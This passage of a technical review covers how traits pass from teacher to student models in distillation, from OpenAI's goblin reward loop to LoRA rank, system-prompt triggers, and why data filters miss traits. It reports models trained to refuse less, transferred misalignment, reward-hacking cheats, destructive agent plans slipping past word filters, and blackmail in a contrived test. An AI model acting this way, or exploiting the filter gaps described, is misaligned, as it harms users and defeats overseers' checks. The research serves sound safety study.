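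After SFT, the student with the exact traces usually performed better. After further training, it performed better only when both students could use the largest amount of computation tested, and the other student did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* identifies the further training as RL and mentions only the advantage with more computation. OpenAI concludes that protecting the exact traces may limit the spread of cyberattack capability. The reversal with less computation weakens the support for that conclusion, and OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep its traces private. The study measured capability, so it doesn't show whether exact traces pass on more of a teacher's unwanted dispositions.

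A student can learn a good deal from a teacher's actions without seeing its reasoning traces. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained students on the teacher's actions in agent transcripts, with the reasoning left blank. A penalty kept each student close to its original way of writing. When the students could reason again, they reasoned in their own style but acted like the teacher. With Qwen3.6-27B as the teacher, Qwen3-4B's success rate on AppWorld, a test of agents that operate everyday apps, rose from 7% to 18%. Adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning raised it to 35%.

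The method also worked with a closed teacher. Training on the visible outputs and reasoning summaries of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna raised the same student's score from 7% to 48% on AppWorld, and from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. These students were supposed to learn from the teacher, so the result is not evidence of hidden transfer. But it does mean that "reasoning removed" in a record describes only the format of the data. A developer who deletes the traces because the teacher reasoned badly should expect the teacher's way of acting to remain in the data.

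### How a reward spread goblins through OpenAI's models

Reward scores change what a model writes, even though they never appear in the training text, and developers may then reuse that writing as data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such case from start to finish. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often, mostly in odd metaphors. OpenAI found the cause only after GPT-5.4, when it noticed that the words clustered in conversations where users had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the model.

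That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so mentions per response were about 78 times as high with it as without it. OpenAI then compared outputs from RL training that contained the creature words with outputs from the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the outputs with creature words. Because the comparison held the task constant, it is fairly good evidence that the reward encouraged the words.

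The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the mentions came from other conversations. During training, mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same relative proportion as mentions with it. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that helps to explain this:

1. The reward favoured a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded outputs contained creature words.
3. The words became more common in the model's rollouts, the outputs it produces during RL.
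4. Developers used model-written rollouts as SFT data.
5. Training on that data made the model still more likely to use the words.

A search of the SFT data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". But RL on one prompt can also directly change behaviour on other prompts. OpenAI reports no comparison run without the reused rollouts, so it is unknown how much of the spread came from reusing them.

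The trait was visible in the text throughout. Anyone who searched the data for "goblin" could find it, so the case demonstrates a feedback loop, not subliminal learning.

OpenAI could also remove the words because they were visible. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, took the reward that favoured goblins out of training, and filtered out training data with creature words. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI resorted to giving its coding tool Codex an instruction that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

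The list in that instruction points to a weakness of searching by word. OpenAI had to discover the other creatures one at a time and found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. If a developer records the prompt and reward behind each rollout, it can retrieve every rollout produced under a faulty reward, whatever words it contains. The same records show which later models trained on those rollouts.

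### A judge that only ranks

Preference labels seem a much narrower route, since the judge writes nothing that the student reads. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether a judge's love of an animal could pass through its choices alone. An unbiased student, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote five continuations of each number list. The judge was a second copy of the same model. For each continuation c, the researchers calculated

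Δs(c) = log p(c | animal prompt) − log p(c | neutral prompt)

where p is the judge's probability for the whole continuation, first with a system prompt about loving the animal and then with a neutral one. They labelled the continuation with the highest score as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected.

There is a simple reason to expect this to work. Rearranging the definition gives

p(c | animal prompt) = p(c | neutral prompt) × exp(Δs(c))

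If the student samples text from the neutral distribution and a developer keeps each continuation with probability proportional to exp(Δs(c)), the remaining text has the same distribution as text written by the animal-loving teacher. Choosing the best of five continuations shifts the text in the same direction, but less precisely. A judge with the same weights as the student can therefore make the student's own writing resemble a biased teacher's.

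The researchers trained some students by SFT on the preferred continuations and others by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected text. Each "normal" student had a "swapped" counterpart trained with the labels reversed, and a control student learned from a neutral judge's choices. All the students then answered 50 versions of a multiple-choice question about their favourite of five animals. The figures below are the gap between the normal and swapped students' preference for the target animal, in points on the paper's scale.

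| Animal | SFT, round 1 | SFT, round 2 | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.22 | 1.92 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion | 2.26 | 3.72 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
| Panda | 1.35 | 1.92 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

DPO had a large effect for cats and lions and almost none for pandas. The gaps between the two students combine a push towards the animal in one with a push away from it in the other, so they overstate what a single biased judge would do. Compared with the control, the normal DPO students gained 5.47 points for cats, 9.51 for lions and 0.29 for pandas. Students trained on numbers a biased teacher wrote gained 6.52 points for cats, 1.40 for lions and 4.64 for pandas. Ranking was nearly as effective as writing for cats, more effective for lions and far less effective for pandas. The paper's error margins cover variation between the 50 questions but not between training runs, so some of these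 differences may be chance.

In the second round, the trained students wrote new continuations, the biased judge ranked them, and the researchers trained the students again. The gap grew for all three animals under SFT and shrank for all three under DPO. The abstract's claim that traits strengthen over repeated rounds therefore holds only for SFT.

The judge chose a winner and a loser from five continuations. There are 20 ways to do this, which comes to about 4.3 bits per sample. Magistrali and colleagues describe the labels as carrying one bit per sample, which would be right if the pair were fixed beforehand.

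Most judges in real pipelines read two answers and say which is better, rather than working from probabilities in this way. When the researchers tried a judge of that kind, biased only by its system prompt, the normal student preferred the target animal more than the swapped student did on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. No effect would give about 50%, so the students, if anything, moved away from the judge's preference. When the judge was also fine-tuned to have the preference, the figures were 84% for lions and 62% for pandas, but 2% for cats. On this evidence, the concern is greatest for pipelines that select text by a model's token probabilities, so a record should state which method the judge used.

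The same goes for a model that filters data, since keeping some texts and dropping others is also a ranking. In a talk reproduced in IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏”* (2026), Zhu Wenjia, who leads work on post-training at ByteDance, cited an industry guess that leading laboratories pretrain on nearly 200 trillion tokens, perhaps half or more of them synthetic. Zhu said that getting 100 trillion usable tokens might require generating 1,000 trillion. This is a competitor's estimate and may be far off, but if developers discard around nine tenths of what they generate, models must be choosing most of what is kept.

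According to Zhu, one reason ByteDance avoids distillation is that a few trillion tokens of good distilled data quickly improve a model, after which the team can no longer tell how good its own pretraining was. Traits are similarly hard to attribute. If outputs from four teachers enter training together, testing the finished student may reveal a trait but not which teacher it came from.

### What EU law requires developers to disclose

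The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose some of this information in a public summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form the summary must take. The requirement has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 for models that were already on the market. According to the notice, enforcement begins on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

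The template's section on synthetic data covers training directly on another model's outputs, including through distillation and AI feedback in reinforcement learning. Providers must state whether they used such data and of what type, such as text or images. They must name any general-purpose models on the market that generated it and link to those models' own summaries where available. They must also give information about any other models they used to generate it, including their own unreleased ones. A provider that modified an existing model must name that model elsewhere in the template, so a reader may be able to work out whether a student shares a base model with one of its teachers.

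The template's questions leave out much of the inventory. They do not require checkpoints, system prompts, sampling settings or the amount of data from each teacher. The template also excludes models that "clean or enrich data", and its examples, such as generated descriptions of images, leave it unclear whether this exclusion covers models that filter or rewrite text. Publicly available synthetic datasets go in a different section, where providers have to name only those that exceed 3% of all the public data of their type used in training. The European Commission designed the summary mainly for people with rights to protect, such as copyright holders, and deliberately limited its technical detail. A developer who wants to trace a trait therefore also needs a private record.

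### A lineage record for one dataset

A lineage record lists the model, checkpoint and prompt that produced each part of a dataset. The invented example below describes a dataset that a company plans to use to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for customer service. Each of the dataset's three parts has its own column because different models shaped them.

| Field | Part A: answers | Part B: rewritten replies | Part C: agent transcripts |
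|---|---|---|---|
| Starting material | 42,000 customer questions | 15,400 replies by human staff | 9,100 tasks in a copy of the refund system |
| Writer | In-house model support-2, checkpoint 1800 | In-house model editor-1, final checkpoint | Closed model used through an API; version name and dates saved |
| Writer's base model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B | Unknown |
| Writer's training data | Previous version of this dataset; record linked | Editing examples by staff; record linked | Unknown |
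| System prompt | "Warm and brief", version 4, full text saved | "Remove personal details", version 2, full text saved | Task instructions, version 1, full text saved |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.8, four answers per question | Temperature 0, one rewrite per reply | Provider's default, one run per task |
| Reasoning | None | None | Provider's summaries; exact traces unavailable |
| Judge | support-2, by written verdict, keeps one answer in four | None | Script that checks the refund |
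| Removed afterwards | 2,000 rude or unsafe answers | 400 replies with names left in | 4,100 failed runs |
| Examples kept | 40,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| Rejected text | Stored | Stored | Stored |
| Matched control | Answers by the untouched base model to the same questions | The staff's original replies | None |

Part A needs the closest attention. The model that wrote it shares a base with the student, also acts as the judge, and was trained on the previous version of the same dataset, so a habit could grow from one version to the next, as the goblins did. Anyone who later copies the record must not change "unknown" to "different" in Part C. The record should also name the planned student, because the risk depends on the pairing of the student with the model that produced the text. If another team used the same files to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B, the shared base would be in Part B, even though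 that part looks at first like only the staff's own replies with the names removed.

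## Estimating whether a trait will carry over

A developer with a lineage record can rank planned runs by their risk of passing on a trait, but cannot give a probability for each. The risk depends on whether the teacher and student share a base model, whether training will change all of the student's weights or only a low-rank addition to them, whether the student will run with the same system prompt in use as in training, and how strongly the teacher shows the trait. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the effect as very brittle, since changing any one of many variables can remove it, and notes that no method yet reliably predicts which traits will transfer.

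Researchers disagree most about low-rank training. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA, which would make it a minor concern for anyone who trains all of a model's weights. Later experiments reproduced much of their evidence but did not support that conclusion.

### How much passes when the base is shared

Most evidence of transfer comes from students that share a base model with their teacher. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a teacher's weakened safety such a student acquires. They weakened two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, by shifting their activations away from a direction associated with refusing harmful requests. The weakened teachers answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and students trained on the answers. A control student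 trained on the unmodified model's answers to the same prompts. The researchers then gave every model 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 judge which responses were unsafe. They define the transfer ratio as

τ = (S_trait − S_control) / (T_trait − T_control)

where S is the rate of unsafe responses from a student and T the rate from a teacher. A ratio of 0 means no transfer, and 1 means that the student's rate rose as much as the teacher's.

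| Steering strength | Llama-2 teacher | Qwen2.5 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 student | Llama-2 τ | Qwen2.5 τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 1% | 4% | 2% | 6% | – | – |
| −0.10 | 14% | 23% | 1% | 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| −0.15 | 45% | 59% | 5% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| −0.20 | 94% | 83% | 25% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| −0.25 | 97% | 92% | 33% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The Llama-2 student stayed about as safe as its control even when its teacher gave unsafe responses to 45% of the requests, but changed sharply when that rate reached 94%. The Qwen student had no such threshold. A ratio measured with one teacher is therefore a poor guide to what a more strongly altered teacher would pass on.

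These ratios may overstate hidden transfer. Konig and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether steering a teacher with a random vector of the same size would also weaken the student. They also discarded only repetitive or broken responses. A teacher less inclined to refuse may give fewer warnings even in harmless answers, so part of the trait may have been faintly visible in the text.

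Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, kept the teacher fixed and varied the data. They made misaligned teachers by training copies of Llama-3.1-8B, each on one narrow kind of harmful response, such as harmful medical advice. These teachers gave misaligned answers to 83.3% of test prompts, compared with 6.7% for the original model. They then trained students with the same base on a teacher's responses to harmless prompts. Students trained on responses to 1,200 varied prompts gave misaligned answers 57.6% of the time, even though another model had removed any response that looked misaligned. The rate was only 25.6% for students trained on responses to 7,500 mathematics problems.

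If the untouched model is used for both controls, the transfer ratios are about 0.66 for the varied prompts and 0.25 for mathematics. The mathematics result is better evidence of hidden transfer because open-ended responses are more likely to contain mild misalignment that a filter would miss. However, a student trained on an ordinary model's solutions would have been a fairer comparison than an untouched model.

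Askin and colleagues also found that a teacher can transfer a trait through text that another model wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses and the teacher supplies only its probabilities for the student's tokens. Students trained this way on the varied prompts reached 67.2%. In a test of soft distillation with Qwen3-14B, a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring supplied the probabilities for text written by a model misaligned on sports summaries. The student gave misaligned answers 51.7% of the time on average, almost the same as when the medical model had written the text (52.8%). With the sports model as teacher, the averages were 12.8% on the medical model's text and 16.4% on its own text.

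So changing the teacher mattered far more than changing the text. A lineage record for such a run should name every model whose probabilities enter the training loss. But this result is not evidence that traits transfer between different base models, because each student shared a base model with the teacher that scored its text. It also doesn't apply to students trained on text alone.

The effect also occurs in models that take images as input. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, trained one teacher to pick a particular animal from each pair of pictures, and a control teacher to pick that animal exactly half the time. Both teachers then counted coloured shapes in other pictures and wrote eight numbers from a range that depended on the count, such as between 25 and 49 for three or four shapes. The researchers kept 8,000 pictures for which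 both teachers had followed the rule, so the two students' training data differed only in the numbers.

When choosing among six animals, the student of the teacher that preferred pandas chose the panda in 40.42% of trials, compared with 30.50% for its control. This gap of 9.92 percentage points (95% interval 7.83 to 12.08) was the largest among many combinations of animal, model and sampling method. It fell to 1.58 points when the teachers sampled their numbers at random instead of always writing the most probable one. For preferences about faces, such as headwear or a beard, the gaps in one 2-billion-parameter model ranged from 1.33 to 3.50 points, and some of the intervals included zero. These effects are much smaller than those in text, but the controls are unusually good. All the students shared a base model with their teacher and trained with rank-8 LoRA, so the study cannot show whether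 either condition is necessary.

### When the base models differ

In the experiments described so far, number lists and unrelated instructions passed on little or nothing when the student had a different base model from the teacher. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) looked for smaller effects. They used two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo, whose developers released variants that differ in their initial random weights, the order of their pretraining data, or the data itself. They found that one set of Pythia variants had been released as having different initial weights but did not have them, so they retrained two models to get a valid comparison.

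The teachers learned to prefer an animal and then wrote number lists for the students to train on. Control students trained with the same settings on lists from the unmodified model. The researchers measured the probability each student gave to the animal's name, rather than counting answers. They ran thousands of combinations of settings and counted how often a student scored higher than every control.

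| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (points) | Largest gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Pythia, different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
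| OLMo, different initial weights and data | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Chance does not explain these results. Among Pythia models that differed in both initial weights and data order, 5,010 runs beat every control. By chance alone, more than 586 would do so only one time in twenty. But the gains were usually tiny when the teacher and student did not share a model, and the medians exclude runs that failed to beat the controls. The strongest transfer between Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general ability to predict text. Transfer between OLMo models was weaker, but training did little damage.

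A shared base is thus a very strong predictor of transfer through unrelated text, but not a requirement. This result is consistent with the earlier derivation, which does not rule out transfer between different bases.

Tang and colleagues also trained students by on-policy distillation, with a control teacher trained on documents without animals. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. Much of this probably isn't hidden transfer in the sense of the owl experiment, because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, which include the probability of "bear" even when the text never mentions an animal. In a variant that used only the teacher's most probable tokens, removing the animal names from the loss eliminated almost all the transfer from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter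 one.

Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. The smallest Pythia model passed the preference to every larger model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. Within one model's pretraining, some checkpoints were better teachers than students. A developer who finds no transfer from model A to model B therefore has little evidence about transfer from B to A.

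A different base model gives much less protection when the text can express the trait, even faintly. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, Draganov and colleagues (2025) used normal-looking text to transfer positive feelings about Catholicism, the United Kingdom and Stalin across model families. They don't consider their method strictly subliminal, because answers to open-ended prompts keep associations with the target that a reader may not notice. The student sometimes acquired a related trait instead. For example, pro-Stalin data produced a love of Lenin.

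In the censorship study by Yu and colleagues, described earlier, the trait did not pass to the student. They wrote 152 pairs of questions, each matching a China-sensitive topic with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the famine during the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor in Ukraine. Judges from four American laboratories scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100. On the 76 pairs about politics, the DeepSeek teacher had a 45-point gap between the two kinds of topic. The American model GPT-OSS-120B had a gap of 0.43 points before training on DeepSeek's financial reasoning and −1.39 points afterward. A copy trained on its own corrected reasoning had a gap of 0.26 points, so it is unlikely that finance training in general was hiding an effect. The result is reassuring about pipelines much like this one, but it comes from one company's study of one finance task. The study did not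 test a student built on DeepSeek's own base model or use training data about politics.

### LoRA rank and the amount of data

To test how LoRA affects transfer, Nief and colleagues generated 10,000 number lists per dataset and trained students based on Qwen2.5-7B at a range of ranks. They usually repeated data generation with six random seeds. Transfer rose and then fell as the rank increased. The rate for wolves, which the untrained model named in 8.9% of its answers, shows the pattern:

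| LoRA rank | Answers naming a wolf |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 9.1% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 16 | 22.0% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 64 | 46.3% |
| 128 | 37.1% |
| 256 | 22.0% |
| 512 | 10.3% |

Transfer peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and did not occur at any rank for dolphins. The exact position of a peak is also uncertain, since the peak for wolves is at rank 64 on another of the paper's measurements. Full fine-tuning produced no transfer. Nief and colleagues found a similar curve with Gemma 3 but no transfer with Llama 3.1. Experiments on favourite trees and bands gave noisier results that usually followed the same pattern.

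Their explanation is that a student can match the teacher's numbers by learning directly which digits are likely, or by acquiring a preference that happens to make those digits likely. At some ranks, LoRA seems to favour the preference. They do not know why the best rank differs between traits.

Blank and colleagues also found that low-rank training transmitted animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, but full fine-tuning did not. The two teams therefore disagree about whether Llama 3.1 is susceptible at all. Some of the teacher's steering vector could still reach the student under full fine-tuning, but less consistently, and Blank and colleagues suggest that the amount was too small to change behaviour.

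*Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank* (Feng, 2026) challenges the conclusion that follows from these results. In preliminary work, Feng and several collaborators used the same Qwen model and checked that each student still wrote coherent text. At the learning rate that Nief and colleagues had used for every rank, they also found that transmission rose and then fell as rank increased. But the best learning rate can depend on the rank, and with the way both teams set α, lower ranks need higher rates. When Feng's team used the best rate for each rank, the low-rank students picked up the trait well, so their earlier weak results had come from a learning rate that was too low.

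With 10,000 examples, no learning rate produced transfer at LoRA rank 256 or under full fine-tuning. When Feng increased the data to 250,000 examples, preferences for owls and dogs transferred at every LoRA rank. Full fine-tuning came close to the LoRA results only as the data grew towards 1 million examples.

Transfer depended on how many different examples the student saw. High-rank students that trained on the same 10,000 examples 40 times, or 400,000 training examples in all, picked up less of the teacher's preference than those that trained on 25,800 examples twice. Feng links this to divergence tokens. A few of the teacher's unusual digits could fit many preferences, but a larger set of different ones fits only the teacher's actual preference. Feng acknowledges that this does not explain why low-rank students need so much less data.

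The 10,000-example threshold may also be specific to the dataset. Feng took the examples from data released by Blank and colleagues, who had used the same random seed for every request. As a result, the first number in each list had an entropy of 6.7 bits, compared with 9.6 bits in freshly generated data. That is roughly the difference between choosing among 100 equally likely numbers and among 800. Freshly generated lists might transmit the trait with fewer examples.

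Transfer also occurs without LoRA. Tang and colleagues obtained it with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, and the original study obtained it in digit networks. The effect of rank can reverse. Feng trained OLMo-2-1B by DPO on ordinary preference pairs, selected because a teacher prompt expressing a love of owls strengthened the model's preference for the chosen answer. Students with higher ranks mentioned owls more often in short stories, but not when asked to name a favourite animal in one word.

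Negative results also depend on how researchers measure the trait. In one of Feng's full fine-tuning runs, the sampled answers almost never named a cat for the first thousand steps, even though the probability of "cat" was rising steadily. The sampling method excluded improbable tokens, so the change did not appear in the answers until "cat" was probable enough. Researchers could therefore have missed a small shift in some of the earlier full fine-tuning experiments that gave negative results, though such a shift would not necessarily matter in practice.

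### The prompt in training and in use

The wolf results above come from students trained and tested with Qwen's default system prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud. When Nief and colleagues tested the rank-32 student with an empty system prompt, it named a wolf in 12.9% of its answers, down from 50.4%. They repeated the experiment with a prompt that calls the model ChatGPT and with no prompt text at all. The table gives the best rate at any rank from 2 to 256.

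| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 13.1% | 19.9% |
| Empty | 2.6% | 19.9% | 19.1% |
| ChatGPT | 1.0% | 13.3% | 97.9% |

In each column, the student trained with the test prompt has the highest rate, and the other two have similar rates. That suggests the mismatched students' rates mostly reflect the test prompt's own effect on the answer. For instance, the student trained with the Qwen prompt had a rate of 19.9% when tested with the ChatGPT prompt, and the student trained with an empty prompt had almost the same rate. The Qwen student's increase over the 8.9% baseline may therefore not be transfer.

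A matching prompt can also matter more than the rank. At rank 2, the Qwen-prompted student named a wolf in 1.0% of its answers and the ChatGPT-prompted student in 61.0%. A developer who chose rank 2 because it looked safe in the first experiment would have been wrong in the second. The prompt's wording matters too. Replacing "Qwen" with "Claude" in the default prompt raised the best rate to 75.8%, while a prompt with no name, "You are helpful", reached only 13.4%.

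Nief and colleagues traced this to particular words in the prompt. When they switched the LoRA weights on only while the model processed the word "Qwen", most of the preference for cats or eagles remained. When the weights were active everywhere except at that word, very little remained. With an empty system prompt, the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the model's played the same role. Removing those markers from training and testing also removed the transfer.

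The trained student thus behaves a little like a model with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. Here the trigger is an ordinary prompt that the developer is likely to keep. If a company fine-tunes its customer-service model with its own system prompt and deploys it with the same prompt, it recreates the conditions in which transfer was strongest. Using a different prompt after training can hide the trait, but the trait may return when someone restores the original one. These experiments used short prompts, number lists and mainly one model, and nobody has shown that students trained on more varied data depend on the prompt as much.

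### How strongly the trait is represented

In Qwen2.5-7B, a trait was more likely to transfer if its steering vector could produce it in the base model. Blank and colleagues found the same relationship in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. A developer who suspects a particular trait can therefore test its steering vector first, which takes far less computation than training a student.

Asking the teacher about its preference may be an even simpler test, and may give much the same information as extracting a vector from it. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, steering strength also correlated with transfer, but the correlation was no longer detectable after they accounted for how strongly the teacher expressed the preference. Differences between the two studies could matter, though. Tang and colleagues used a small model without chat training and teachers that had learned the preference through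 fine-tuning, whereas Blank and colleagues mainly used prompted teachers.

Neither test is enough to show that a teacher is safe. Tang and colleagues trained some teachers on documents that stated a preference for bears at the beginning and others on documents that stated it at the end. The two groups were about equally biased, but the teachers trained on statements at the beginning passed on much less of the preference. Writing the statements in the first person strengthened the teacher's preference but reduced the transfer. The Llama-2 student described earlier also stayed safe while its teacher became considerably less safe. A strong trait in the teacher is a reason for concern, but its strength does not determine how much of it the student will acquire.

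### Is subliminal learning a LoRA artifact?

The claim explains why results with open models have been hard to reproduce. Someone who tries one rank, one learning rate and 10,000 examples may miss a trait that would transfer under other settings, and someone who changes the system prompt before testing may find no transfer at all. The claim also implies that low-rank training on a small dataset, which is how many people adapt open models, is high-risk.

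The evidence suggests that low-rank training (LoRA) lets a trait pass with much less data when a student learns from number lists. LoRA is not necessary for transfer, which also occurs under full fine-tuning in both Qwen2.5-7B and a small Pythia model, so calling transfer an "artifact" of LoRA overstates its causal role. Full fine-tuning gives a developer partial protection when the dataset is small, but it may not protect a student trained on hundreds of thousands of different examples from one teacher.

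Neither side can settle the artifact claim for commercial fine-tuning services. The original study got its most consistent results from GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's service, and Nief and colleagues point out that OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains a model. The results fit the artifact claim if the service uses LoRA, but they are strong evidence against it if the service changes all the weights. Customers who cannot find out which method a service uses should assume low-rank training. They can still answer the remaining questions, because they control the system prompt and know how many examples they upload.

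Less is known about production training. A large developer can easily collect more than the million examples that full fine-tuning needed in Feng's experiments, but those examples all came from one teacher with one strong preference. A production dataset mixes output from several teachers with human text, the student often goes through further training, and the traits of concern may be weaker than a prompted preference for owls. Mixing might dilute a trait until it has no effect, or a large enough share from one teacher might still transmit it. None of the experiments discussed here measures how large that share would need to be.

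### Conditions that raise or lower the risk

Of the three parts of the invented customer-service dataset, Part A would rank as the most likely to pass on a trait. The model that wrote it shares a base model with the student, Part A contains 40,000 different answers, and the company will probably deploy the student with a similar system prompt. Full fine-tuning would lower the estimate somewhat, but not enough to ignore the shared base.

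| Condition | Effect on the risk | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher and student share a base model | Raises it greatly | Strong: several teams, matched controls, text and images; mostly models of up to 14 billion parameters |
| Different bases, text unrelated to the trait | Lowers it greatly, but not to zero | Moderate: the original study found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, and Tang and colleagues found mostly small effects in small models |
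| Different bases, text that can express the trait | Gives little protection | Moderate: shown for attitudes to people, places and institutions, and consistent with Google DeepMind's hereditary traits |
| LoRA with about 10,000 examples | Raises it, by an amount that varies with rank and learning rate | Strong for number lists in 7-billion-parameter models, weak for other data |
| Full fine-tuning with about 10,000 examples | Lowers it | Moderate: three teams agree, but all used number lists |
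| Full fine-tuning with several hundred thousand different examples or more | Removes much of that protection | Limited: one preliminary post by Feng |
| Same system prompt in training and use | Raises it | Moderate: very large effects, from one team and mainly one model |
| Different system prompt in use | Lowers it while that prompt is in place | Moderate, from the same experiments; the trait may return with the original prompt |
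| Student learns from the teacher's probabilities | Raises it, even if another model wrote the text | Moderate: Askin and colleagues and Tang and colleagues, with different traits |
| Teacher shows the trait strongly | Raises it, sometimes only above a threshold | Moderate: the threshold in Konig and colleagues' study appeared in one of two models |
| Different bases, and training data that gives the trait no occasion to appear | Lowers it | Limited: one company's study of censorship and financial reasoning |

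## Filtering the text and what it misses

Developers usually filter a dataset they have ranked as risky before trying more resource-intensive measures. Filtering requires no retraining and can be used even on data of unknown origin. Most pipelines combine several content filters, ranging from rules a computer can check exactly to human review of a sample, and each supports a different claim about the remaining data.

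### The usual filters

A format rule accepts or rejects an example by its form alone. As is typical in this research, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* uses outputs that leave little room for words, such as number lists and continuations of chess games. A computer can check a format rule exactly, so the developer can be sure that every remaining example obeys it. But ten numbers between 0 and 999 can form 10³⁰ different lists, so one list that passes can still carry up to about 100 bits of information about the model that wrote it.

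Word-list filters remove examples that contain particular strings. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) describes a filter that enforces a format, removes the trait's name and its close variants, and keeps sampling until enough examples pass. The agent study *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* used 25 patterns for words such as "delete", "purge" and "wipe", and discarded the whole transcript when one matched. A call to a tool named purge_records still got through because of how the pattern handled word boundaries. Even when a filter removes every listed string, the same idea may remain in other words.

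A model judge classifies each example by whether it shows the trait, so it can catch a paraphrase. The agent study used Qwen2.5-14B as the judge, with instructions to flag any plan that even hinted at disposing of something, and to flag it when unsure. In a trial, the judge flagged all five destructive plans that contained none of the listed words and passed all three harmless ones. This shows that the judge can work, but five plans are too few to estimate how many it would miss. A judge that catches only 55% of such plans would still flag all five about one time in twenty.

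People can catch what a model judge misses, but only in the examples they read. For *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, a researcher read many of the roughly 150 examples in a training set and found two or three cheats that the judge had passed. Nobody can read most of a large dataset, so reviewers have to sample. If a reviewer draws n examples at random and finds none with the trait, the 95% upper limit on the share that has it is about 3/n. For example, if 300 answers drawn from a set of 40,000 all look clean, up to about 1% of the set, or 400 answers, could still have the trait at that confidence level. This limit applies only to examples the reviewer would recognise as having the trait.

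### Seven explanations for a failed filter

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran into the limits of filtering on realistic training data. In June 2026 Google DeepMind reported that filtering SFT data often works surprisingly poorly, and tried to find out why by following three of Gemini's hereditary traits:

- **Negative emotion.** The team repeatedly told the model that it was wrong, and a judge model rated the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.
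- **Date confusion.** The team gave the model 800 prompts to summarise documents dated 2026 and counted how often it doubted the date.
- **Blackmail.** The team used a modified version of a contrived test, called agentic misalignment, that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail someone.

It considered seven hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Why removing bad examples would not remove the trait |
|---|---|
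| Simple generalisation | Very mild examples of the trait stay in the data, and the student generalises from them to the strong form |
| Subliminal learning | Teacher and student started from the same weights, so even unrelated answers carry the trait |
| Persona from pretraining | The model learned about a Gemini character in pretraining, and some SFT data, such as answers about its identity, leads it to adopt that character with all its traits |
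| Persona from SFT | The student infers from the data as a whole what kind of assistant it should be, and that kind of assistant also has the trait |
| Underspecification | The SFT prompts do not settle how to behave where the trait appears, so the model falls back on habits from pretraining |
| Bad prompts | The choice of prompts causes the trait whoever answers them, as a diet of trick questions might |
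| Fixed in pretraining | Any SFT data would produce an assistant with the trait |

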